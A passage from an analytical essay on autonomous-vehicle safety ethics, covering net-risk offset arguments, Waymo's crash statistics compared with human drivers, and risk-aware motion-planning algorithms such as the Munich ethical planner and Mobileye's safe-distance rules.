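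This is a good argument for driving decisively within the law. Other road users can predict a clear, early move more easily than a series of false starts, and a pedestrian is better off with a car that plainly stops than with one that creeps. Turning down every risk setting therefore does not necessarily make the roads safer.

The risk of provoking impatient drivers does little to justify speeding. By the rule of thumb that deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, traffic doing 44 km/h kills about 4.6 times as many people as traffic doing 30. For 44 to be the safer speed, impatient drivers behind a car doing 30 would have to cause more than three and a half times as many deaths as the slower traffic itself. The rule of thumb is crude, but no plausible correction makes that likely on a residential street. The car can also pull over to let the queue pass.

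The defence does not justify rolling stops at empty junctions, because Tesla's conditions allowed them only when nobody was nearby who might be annoyed by a full stop. It also does not justify passing a stopped school bus, because everyone behind the car has to stop as well.

For the remaining cases, the companies could prove their point. Waymo could count how often other drivers ran into its cars, or overtook them across a solid line, before and after the change in 2025, and compare those figures with the distances its cars kept from pedestrians and cyclists in the same months. If the overtaking fell and the distances stayed the same, both passengers and other road users would have gained from the bolder driving.

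## Whether being safer on average permits risks to particular people

A company that can't show that its bolder driving makes anyone safer has another defence. Its cars may injure so many fewer people than human drivers do that it could give up some of that safety for speed and still leave everyone better off than before. The offset argument, as it might be called, goes like this:

1. Over the same distance, a self-driving fleet on a cautious setting would injure far fewer people than human drivers.
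2. On a faster setting, it would injure slightly more people than on the cautious one, but still far fewer than human drivers.
3. So replacing human drivers with the faster fleet lowers everyone's risk.
4. Nobody can reasonably complain about a change that lowers their own risk.
5. So the company may choose the faster setting.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on evidence about a particular fleet. Step 3 doesn't follow from them, because some people's risk can rise while the total falls. Step 4 assumes that people may compare their risk only with what it used to be. Suppose a water company halves the lead in a town's water and could remove the rest for a few pence per household. The residents are better off than before, but they can still complain about the remaining lead.

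### When the total falls and pedestrians lose

Imagine a city of a million people where self-driving cars replace human drivers, with these invented results:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 35 | −45 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40 |

Suppose that everyone in the city walks about the same amount and that nine people in ten also travel by car. A car user's yearly risk of being killed falls from about 109 to 64 in a million. The risk to Ruth, who never rides in a car, rises from 20 to 25 in a million. The fleet has made 900,000 people safer and 100,000 less safe.

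Ruth is still less likely to be killed than a car user, as a defender of the fleet could point out, but car users get to travel by car in return for their risk.

The sensible response is for the city to keep the fleet, since banning it would lead to 40 more deaths a year, and to change whatever is killing the extra pedestrians. American regulators did something similar with airbags in the 1990s. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the dead included dozens of children in front seats. To prevent such deaths without banning airbags, regulators let manufacturers fit less forceful ones and urged parents to put children in the back.

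The condition has to concern everyone's risk beforehand, not what actually happens to each person, because any large fleet will kill some people whom human drivers would not have hit.

The condition can't cover every possible group either. Suppose human drivers would kill an average of five people a year in each of 20 small groups, while the self-driving fleet kills an average of four. All 20 groups are safer with the fleet, yet in a typical year about four of them will have six or more deaths by chance and seem worse off. A reasonable condition would therefore apply to groups identifiable in advance, such as pedestrians or wheelchair users, and to increases too large or persistent to be chance.

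### The case against relying on net risk

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, agree in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they deny that this is enough. Several of their objections apply directly to the offset argument.

They first consider the transfer of risk from one group to another, and quote Goodall's view that a self-driving car might be unacceptable if it killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though 900 fewer people would die overall. They would be especially concerned if the extra harm fell on a vulnerable group, such as children, road workers, people with limited mobility or people with darker skin. A company can also shift risk over time by exposing today's road users to an immature car so that it can learn to protect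 future road users.

Koopman and Widen also want to hold the software to a human driver's standard of care on every trip. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty if they run a red light while drunk and hit someone. As they put it, a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a self-driving car runs a red light and kills somebody on a crossing, the manufacturer should likewise be held responsible, however many deaths its other cars have prevented.

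This argument is persuasive about liability, but it doesn't settle whether the fleet should be on the road. A hospital can pay for a surgeon's negligent operation and stay open. The company can likewise be made to pay for each negligent crash and still be allowed to run the cars, and having to pay gives it a reason to fix them.

Their strongest objection to the offset argument is about how the remaining deaths happen. In one of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolls through a stop sign. In the invented city, that would mean two pedestrian deaths instead of 20. Pedestrians as a group would be much safer, so step 3 still holds. But the cars could have stopped, and two people died to save passengers a second or two at each junction. The 18 lives saved don't justify those deaths, because cars that stopped would have saved the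 18 too.

This is why Koopman and Widen want companies and regulators to examine particular behaviours as well as totals. A good overall record with pedestrians, for example, would not excuse Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses.

Koopman and Widen also object to excluding crashes in which someone else was legally at fault. Suppose other drivers run into a company's robotaxis twice as often as they run into human-driven cars, because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind may get the blame every time, but the braking still makes the road more dangerous. Koopman and Widen would require a company to do better than human drivers both in crashes where it is at fault and in crashes overall.

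### What it costs to wait

The usual objection to strict conditions is that they keep safer cars off the road while people go on dying. Koopman and Widen attribute the best-known version to Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, whose 2017 report popularised the idea that cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers should be on the road. RAND compared introducing slightly safer cars early with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that starting early could prevent more harm. Waymo cites this modelling to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

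In the invented city, the argument is strong. Suppose engineers need a year to reduce pedestrian deaths from 25 to 15, whether or not the cars are already in service. If the city admits the fleet now, 60 people die that year, compared with 100 if it waits. Either way, 50 die each year afterwards, so waiting results in 40 more deaths and has no benefit.

The example assumes that the company will fix the problem once its cars are in service, when it has less reason to hurry. It also assumes that one bad year won't turn the public against the technology. Koopman and Widen expect a narrow focus on net risk to reduce public trust in the industry, which could delay the benefits for longer than a careful start would.

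More importantly, regulators can admit the fleet on conditions instead of accepting it as it is or keeping it off the road. If the extra pedestrians die because the cars drive fast on shopping streets, the company can lower the speed there while it works on something better. The argument about delay is strong against conditions that take years to meet, such as statistical proof that a fleet kills fewer people, but it gives a company hardly any reason to refuse one that it can meet by changing a setting.

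The British government uses the argument about delay in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. It proposes to require self-driving cars to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and expects that a higher standard would delay the cars and their safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. One respondent warned that if a higher standard made the cars seem too cautious, human drivers might become more aggressive.

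### Waymo's record with people outside its cars

When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies each claimed one to three million miles of driving, too few for anyone to conclude much about serious harm. Waymo researchers have since analysed the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than for human drivers over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer for cyclists and for motorcyclists.

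By June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its cars with all passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in those areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. The choice of roads affects the comparison because some types of road are much more dangerous than others. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type is about five times the rate on the safest.

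| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

These results are excellent for people outside Waymo's cars, unlike the invented city, where the opposite happened. Pedestrians gained more than road users in general. Seven crashes is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and its cars' true average was 14, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent.

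People don't report all their crashes, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the human figure in its comparison accordingly. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, and the reduction for pedestrians about 89 per cent.

Another possible distortion is that robotaxis often travel empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes reported by all American operators and found that about half of the driverless cars involved had no passengers. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. This hardly affects the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, because an empty car can still injure people outside it.

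Researchers outside Waymo have also found a large reduction in crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' rate in the same areas and years. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven ones. Waymo's cars therefore don't seem to invite rear-end crashes, though Koopman and Widen reasonably worry about robotaxis that do.

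The figures also bear on Waymo's move to more assertive driving in 2025. About four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles came after January of that year, and the reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have held steady or improved. A large increase in injuries would probably have shown up, but a smaller harm could still be hidden. The software may have improved in other ways at the same time, and more assertive driving may have cancelled out part of that improvement, which is the trade the offset argument defends.

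### What the totals leave out

Waymo can't yet say whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are too rare. Koopman and Widen give a national average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's whole distance would have been involved in three or four deaths. If a fifth of those killed were pedestrians, the expected number of pedestrian deaths would be less than one. So nobody can tell from Waymo's record whether a fleet like the one in the invented city is sacrificing pedestrians to save occupants.

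The seven pedestrian crashes are also too few to analyze separately for children, wheelchair users and everyone else. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways.

A crash counts in Waymo's comparison only if something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo pulls out and a cyclist swerves into the kerb to avoid it, the cyclist's injury doesn't count. The human figures have the same gap, so it doesn't necessarily favour Waymo, but it may conceal some of the harm that assertive driving does.

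An average safety record also leaves out harm caused by other people's reactions to automated cars. Human drivers sometimes follow automated cars more closely than they would a human driver, or pull out into smaller gaps in front of them. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) put 36 drivers through a supervised online experiment and sorted them into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups. The aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around automated cars and were more likely to behave aggressively towards them than towards human-driven ones. The study relied on a questionnaire, which is weak evidence of how people drive. But if an impatient driver overtakes a robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash won't appear in the robotaxi's record, and the robotaxi's careful driving won't have protected the cyclist.

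### Why Waymo's record doesn't cover other companies

Waymo's results depend on its own sensors, software and choice of streets. In San Francisco, the driverless cars of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, according to Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Each company had driven only about a million miles or less without a driver, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the difference is a reason not to assume that one company's safety record applies to another's cars.

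Outsiders can't make the comparison for most other companies. American operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and ten crashes could be a good record or a bad one depending on the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* names Waymo as the only operator that voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

Without mileage data, Jang compares the kinds of crash each side has. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be close to one to two. This is mildly encouraging about other companies' cars, but it doesn't show how often they crash or how they behave around pedestrians.

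In Jang's study, a language model was also used to analyse operators' accounts of crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. Jang thinks the model's errors reflected how the operators had described the crashes. A regulator who relied on the companies' accounts could make the same mistake.

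### Which drivers to compare with

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars without automatic braking. It is still a reasonable comparison for deciding whether to admit a fleet, because the fleet might replace those people's driving. But the drivers it replaces may not be average. One passenger might otherwise have driven home drunk, while another would have hired a sober taxi driver, who is much less dangerous.

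A careful driver is a better measure of what pedestrians are entitled to expect, but nobody can calculate careful drivers' crash rate because there are no good figures for how far they drive. Waymo's results partly get around this. A careful driver would have to be about 13 times as safe as the average one to match its record with pedestrians, and between five and six times as safe to match its record for injury crashes of every kind. Few people could produce evidence that they drive that safely. For a fleet only 20 per cent safer than average, though, the choice of baseline might well decide whether it passes.

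Koopman and Widen also compare a self-driving car with the same car driven by a human. They imagine self-driving cars with 10 per cent fewer deaths than average, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The self-driving software makes these cars more dangerous, but by less than the braking makes them safer. They call this a "risk subsidy". Something similar may have happened with driver assistance. They cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one such feature had 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off. A risk subsidy doesn't seem to explain Waymo's results. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than recent models driven by humans.

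None of these comparisons can justify a faster setting, because the company could have run the same car on a more cautious one. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars would have had five pedestrian injury crashes instead of seven if they had driven more cautiously. Waymo could not defend the extra two by pointing to the 86 that its cars prevented, because the more cautious cars would have prevented those too. It would have to show that the time saved by driving faster justified two more injury crashes.

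The offset argument can still succeed if people won't use the cautious cars. On these figures, for every 271 million miles of human driving it replaces, the fleet prevents 88 pedestrian injury crashes on the cautious setting and 86 on the faster one. If the faster setting led the fleet to replace 3 per cent more human driving, it would prevent more of these crashes in total. Pedestrians themselves would then be safer, and Ruth would have little to complain about. But the company would need evidence that the extra passengers would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride removes hardly any human driving from the road, and adds another car for Ruth to avoid.

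## Writing limits on risk into the driving software

A company that wanted to stop its cars from endangering cyclists to save a minute would have to build that decision into the motion planner. It could add a penalty for other people's risk to the cost function, or it could set a limit on that risk and have the planner reject any path that exceeds it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) do both in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They developed their planner at the Technical University of Munich and published the work in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023. Geisslinger then corrected it and tested it further in a doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

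### From a path to a risk for each person

Ten times a second, the Munich planner generates possible paths for the next two seconds. It combines several sideways positions with several target speeds and draws a smooth curve from the car's current position to each combination.

It then estimates the chance that each path would lead to a collision with each road user nearby. A neural network takes up to two seconds of a road user's past movement, together with a map, and predicts a cloud of future positions that is densest in the middle. The chance of a collision at any moment is roughly the share of the cloud that the car's body would cover. Some of each cloud lies off the road, where a vehicle could not be, and Geisslinger concedes that this makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision. The estimate also ignores errors in detecting and locating people. *Risk Estimation for Automated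 Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that covers each vehicle with overlapping circles that stick out slightly beyond the bodywork, so the calculated risk comes out too high rather than too low.

The planner also needs to know how badly a collision would hurt each person. It first works out how abruptly each party's velocity would change, which is the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 36 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The closing speed is 5 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts the change in velocity, Δv, into the probability of a serious injury:

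harm = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bΔv − k))

Here a and b come from the crash records, and k depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own curve, because the same change in velocity hurts them more. The model leaves out age, sex and property damage.

The designers also made the planner treat impacts on the driver's and passenger's sides as equally serious. Crash records show more harm from impacts on the driver's side, but only because somebody is more often sitting there. Without the correction, the planner would have treated a crash into the passenger's side as less serious even with a passenger in the seat.

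Finally, for each moment along the path, the planner multiplies the chance of a collision by the harm it would do to that person, and takes the highest result as that person's risk. Every path then has a list of risks, one for each road user, including the car's occupants.

### Which paths the planner may choose

The planner sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest contains paths the car can't physically drive, and the next contains paths with a predicted collision. Above those are paths that exceed a cap on risk, called the maximum acceptable risk. The remaining paths are valid and make up the top level. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any paths. If it has valid paths, it weighs risk against travel time and comfort. Otherwise, it considers only risk. It therefore never chooses a path above the cap to save time when a valid path is available.

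To compare the paths that remain, the planner calculates a risk cost from four terms:

1. The average-risk term adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users.
2. The equality term averages the differences in risk between every pair of road users, so an uneven distribution scores worse.
3. The worst-off term takes the most severe harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, and scales it down so that it doesn't swamp the others.
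4. The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

For the responsibility term, the planner maps where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule. If a cyclist could reach the point of a predicted collision only by breaking a rule, such as by running a red light, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible and gives less weight to the cyclist's risk. It also assigns motorists a small share of responsibility however well they drive, because their vehicles are heavy and fast.

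Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of self-driving cars in the knowledge that the cars will stop. They admit that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. Children are a more common problem. The model deliberately ignores age, so it would discount the risk to a six-year-old chasing a ball as much as the risk to an adult who ought to know better.

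The preprint also has a misprint in the formula that combines the terms. It subtracts the average-risk term instead of the responsibility term that the text calls for, so average risk would cancel out. Correcting the misprint isn't enough, because the preprint divides everyone's risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. If there were two road users and one had a discount of 0.6, that person's risk would count for 0.5 minus 0.6, or −0.1, and the planner could improve its score by endangering them. Geisslinger recognises this danger in the dissertation and divides the discount as well. The person's risk then counts for 0.5 minus 0.3, or 0.2, which is less than the other person's 0.5 but still above zero.

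### Overtake or wait

In this example, a car comes up behind a cyclist and can either overtake or follow. All the numbers are invented. Overtaking gives the car a risk of 0.001 and the cyclist a risk of 0.010. Following lowers the cyclist's risk to 0.002 and leaves the car's at 0.001, but adds a delay penalty of 0.006. Every weight is 1, and the example omits the worst-off and responsibility terms.

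| What the planner counts | Cost of overtaking | Cost of following | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own risk and delay | 0.001 | 0.007 | Overtake |
| Average risk and delay | 0.0055 | 0.0075 | Overtake |
| Average risk, equality and delay | 0.0145 | 0.0085 | Follow |
| Average risk and delay, with a cap of 0.005 | Not allowed | 0.0075 | Follow |

The second planner weights the cyclist's risk and the car's equally, and it still overtakes. Equal weighting prevents a car from favouring its occupant's safety, but the car can still put a cyclist at extra risk for the occupant's convenience if it saves enough time to outweigh that risk.

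The equality term changes the decision because it adds 0.009, the difference between the two risks, to the total for overtaking and only 0.001 to the total for following. But it can also favour an option that raises the safer person's risk and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose the car could also overtake in a way that raised its occupant's risk to 0.010 and left the cyclist's unchanged. The average would be 0.010 and the difference zero, so the total would be 0.010. The planner would choose this over ordinary overtaking, which has a total of 0.0145. With these two terms, levelling down can happen whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk. In this example, equality needs just over a quarter of that weight to make the car follow, so a moderate weight would protect the cyclist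 without levelling down.

Averaging causes a second problem. Suppose eight more people are in view, and neither path puts them at any risk. The cyclist is in as much danger as before, but the planner now divides that danger among ten people instead of two, while the penalty for delay stays the same. Even with the equality term, overtaking now has a total penalty of about 0.0033 and following about 0.0069, so the car overtakes. A planner that added up the risks without dividing them would follow, with or without the bystanders, because overtaking would have a penalty of 0.011 and following 0.009. Geisslinger and colleagues divide so that the weights have the same effect in busy and quiet scenes, but this means that the presence of bystanders who are in no danger can lead the car to put a cyclist at greater risk.

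The cap avoids both problems because it applies to each person's risk separately, so it rules out overtaking whether there are two people in the scene or ten.

### When the principles conflict

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises the planner. According to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles directly conflict in certain situations.

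The worst-off term is an obvious target for the first complaint. It goes back to John Rawls, who argued that a just society should arrange its basic institutions to benefit its worst-off members. Rawls was concerned with how people's whole lives go, whereas the planner applies the term to possible injuries in the next two seconds, regardless of how likely they are. In an example from the dissertation, two people can either suffer certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, or each face a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The worst-off term favours the certain injuries. That may be defensible in this case, but the term would favour them just as strongly if the chance of the greater harm were one in a million.

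The principles do conflict, as Geisslinger also shows. The equality principle alone would favour certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury to one of them, because the first option treats them the same. The designers don't appear to have published a direct reply to the critique, but the dissertation uses such cases to argue that a planner needs several principles, since each gives absurd results by itself.

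Combining the principles prevents the most absurd results, but it turns a disagreement about principles into one about weights, which is no easier to settle. It also allows trades that some of the principles' defenders would reject. For example, a weighted sum can justify more total harm if equality improves enough. Berkey would reject that trade however large the gain in equality, because Berkey puts reducing total harm first.

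The preprint leaves society to set the weights and the cap, and suggests that different countries or even individuals might want different ones. Letting individuals choose the weights would bring back the problem with the ethical knob.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public library of traffic situations, some recorded from real traffic and others invented to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility term, gave the remaining terms equal weights, and didn't settle on a value for the cap. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which left risk out of its calculations.

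The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group. Outsiders, especially vulnerable road users, faced much less risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar under both. But the total harm to outsiders from crashes that occurred in the simulation was about the same under the two planners. The researchers attributed this mismatch to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

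Geisslinger later reran the scenarios with weights from a small online survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off term. This time there was a difference in the crashes. In the table, 1 is the greatest possible harm to one party in one crash.

| Planner | Harm to own car | Harm in other vehicles | Harm to vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three terms combined | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
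| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off term only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Risk ignored | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the self-driving car, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the self-driving car. People in other vehicles may be better able to bear the harm than a cyclist, but like the cyclist, they did not choose the self-driving car's trip.

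The simplest planner, which minimised average risk, protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the combined planner and had the lowest total risk. The equality term by itself protected them best but put the car's occupants at much greater risk, as expected from levelling down. The worst-off term did badly for everybody. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from counting everyone's risk at all, and the more elaborate principles add little.

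The evidence is thin, though. As few as two very severe crashes could account for the gap of 1.91 between the selfish and combined planners in harm to vulnerable road users. The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. In a 2023 competition based on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36 per cent of them in the first phase and 50 per cent in the second.

Geisslinger also compared the planners' paths scene by scene and saw hardly any difference. That fits what Bonnefon's team and Goodall expected of small adjustments.

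### Where to set the cap

In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car is stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap on risk, the car overtakes, because the cost function allows more risk the further the car falls below its target speed. With a cap of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, even though the software has no specific rule about scooters or passing distances.

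The cap on risk works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. When Geisslinger shortened the plan from two seconds to one, the planner couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking before the car began to overtake.

Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced the total harm across the 2,000 scenarios from 15.21 to 12.00. The cap hardly changed how the harm was divided between groups. A stricter cap of one in a million brought the total back up to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulated traffic, which doesn't brake for a car that slows down.

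A cap on each plan, like a threshold for each trip, doesn't limit the total danger from a fleet. An hour of driving contains 1,800 two-second stretches. A car that stayed at the cap of one in ten million throughout would be expected to seriously injure somebody about once every 5,600 hours, which is far too often for a fleet that drives millions of hours. Cars are well below the cap nearly all the time, but the cap doesn't guarantee that. A company would therefore also need a limit on the total risk from all its cars' trips.

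### A planner that learns to stay within a limit

Engineers can read the Munich planner's formula, but many newer planners learn by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) tried to limit the risk that such a planner imposes. During training, their planner earns a reward for keeping up its speed, making progress and arriving. It also receives a separate risk score, which they calculate with the Munich harm model and its first three terms. Training aims to maximise the reward while keeping the risk score below a limit that the engineers choose. The training process raises the penalty for risk when the score is too high and lowers it when the score is low enough, to find a weighting of risk against progress that meets the limit.

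They trained the planner on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. At the strictest of three limits, they got these results, with the spread after each average:

| Planner | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical: limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| Selfish: limit on own risk | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
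| Separate baseline with no risk cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |

Both limits were associated with much lower risk to others than the baseline. The difference between the ethical and selfish versions was small compared with the spread, though it was in the same direction at the other two limits. Li and Okhrin also conclude that considering other people makes the car safer for its own occupants. Their results supported this at two of the limits, but at the loosest, the selfish version was safer for its own car.

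In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road while traffic queued in the opposite lane. The baseline planner overtook the cyclist with a very small gap, but the ethical planner stayed behind.

A limit in training seems to work better than a fixed penalty. When Li and Okhrin subtracted a risk penalty from the reward instead, risk to others was about 0.16 in both the ethical and selfish versions. But only their full design, which replayed rare, dangerous moments more often, met its limit during training. Without that replay technique, the ethical version's risk to others at the strictest limit was also about 0.16. So a learned planner may break the limit its engineers set, whereas the Munich planner checks every path against the cap before choosing one.

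Part of the reward is also questionable. Arriving earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, as does driving off the road. These numbers are meant to make training work, not to value a pedestrian's life, but they still influence how the planner drives. A company that used them would have to explain why running someone over should count the same as driving off the road.

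Li and Okhrin calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from recordings of where these people actually went, with some random error added. A car on a real street has no recording of where people will go, so the planner might be worse there at protecting pedestrians and cyclists, who need protection most.

### How predictable the car is to other people

Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The planner may calculate that there is enough room, but the other driver hasn't seen the car coming and may brake or swerve. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* describes a planner that accounts for this by estimating the risk of each collision twice, once from the car's point of view and once from that of the other road user, who may be less sure of what the car will do. The planner can then minimise the car's own risk, the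 others' risk or the average of the two.

The researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving. Compared with the planner that minimised only its own car's risk, the planner that used the average raised the risk to its own car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only the others' risk worked worst, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making other people much safer than the averaging planner did.

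The fairer planner delayed its passengers very little. In the junction scenarios, which made up 547 of the 683, the car travelled about 52 metres on average under both the selfish and the balanced planner. This could somewhat reassure carmakers who fear that customers will reject an impartial car, though simulated junctions differ greatly from a daily commute.

The main weakness is that the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high. They also assumed that other people's best guess about the car's path is correct. When the uncertainty was low, the car merged into a narrower gap. If a real car's software wrongly classed a cyclist as having noticed the car, the car would drive more aggressively just when the cyclist was least prepared. The percentages measure the planner's own risk estimates, not injuries, and the planner was designed to reduce those estimates.

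### Mobileye's safe distances

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues published in 2017, defines minimum safe distances rather than estimating how likely a collision is or who would get hurt. A car that gets too close must respond, usually by braking. As long as the car keeps these distances, the rules don't restrict how its planner drives.

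For a car following another, the minimum gap is:

gap = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the one in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The car behind takes r seconds to react, accelerates at rate a in the meantime, and then brakes at rate b or harder. If the gap is at least this long, the two cars won't touch.

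Suppose a self-driving car is following another car, both are doing 50 km/h, and the reaction time is half a second. If the self-driving car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared (a) during that half second and then brakes at 4 (b), while the car in front brakes at 8 (B), the minimum gap is about 23 metres. If the engineers assume that their car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the minimum falls to about 14 metres. So a company can still trade safety for speed under these rules by making more optimistic assumptions about braking.

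A minimum distance is useful because an inspector can measure it on the road without having to trust the company's estimates of probability. But the rules don't reward leaving more than the minimum, such as an extra half-metre for a nervous cyclist, so a planner could have the car pass every cyclist at exactly the minimum distance to save time.

Another concern is that the rules are built around blame. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this kind of safety as a guarantee that the car won't be responsible for an accident, which doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt. They cite early research suggesting that planners relying only on responsibility might put avoiding blame ahead of preventing crashes. Mobileye's fifth rule, which requires the car to avoid any crash it can without causing another, partly addresses this. A company could also set fixed distances as a minimum and weigh everyone's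 risk to decide how much more room to leave.

### Traffic that doesn't react

In the Munich simulations and in *Considering Perspectives*, the other road users follow a fixed script, so they don't brake, swerve or wait for the self-driving car. In one of the invented CommonRoad scenarios, the car has to turn left between two oncoming vehicles because the vehicle behind will otherwise drive into it. On a real road, the driver behind would almost certainly stop.

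Scripted traffic makes caution look more dangerous than it is, so these tests can't show how strict a cap on risk should be. They may also exaggerate the danger of some assertive driving, since a real driver would often brake to let the car in. But they leave out any harm people suffer in reacting to the car.

The responsibility term went untested for the same reason. In these scenarios, only the self-driving car can avoid a collision, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone else should have done so. Part of the argument for the term is that pedestrians would become more careful if cars gave less weight to the risk to people who break the rules, but the simulations cannot test this either. Without evidence of that effect, a company that used the term would be reducing people's protection in the hope of changing their behaviour.

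The next step would be to test the software on real roads. In February 2023, TUM (2023) announced plans to test the planner on its research vehicle, EDGAR, but Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted that October, still describes this as future work. The prototype was also too slow. It needed about 2.7 milliseconds per path, so comparing 100 paths would take 270 milliseconds, but the planner is supposed to start again every 100 milliseconds. Most of the extra time went on estimating the risks. Calculating the ethical terms from those estimates took almost no time, so a company whose software already estimates everyone's risk can't object that weighing it fairly would take too long.

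### Whether outsiders can check the weights

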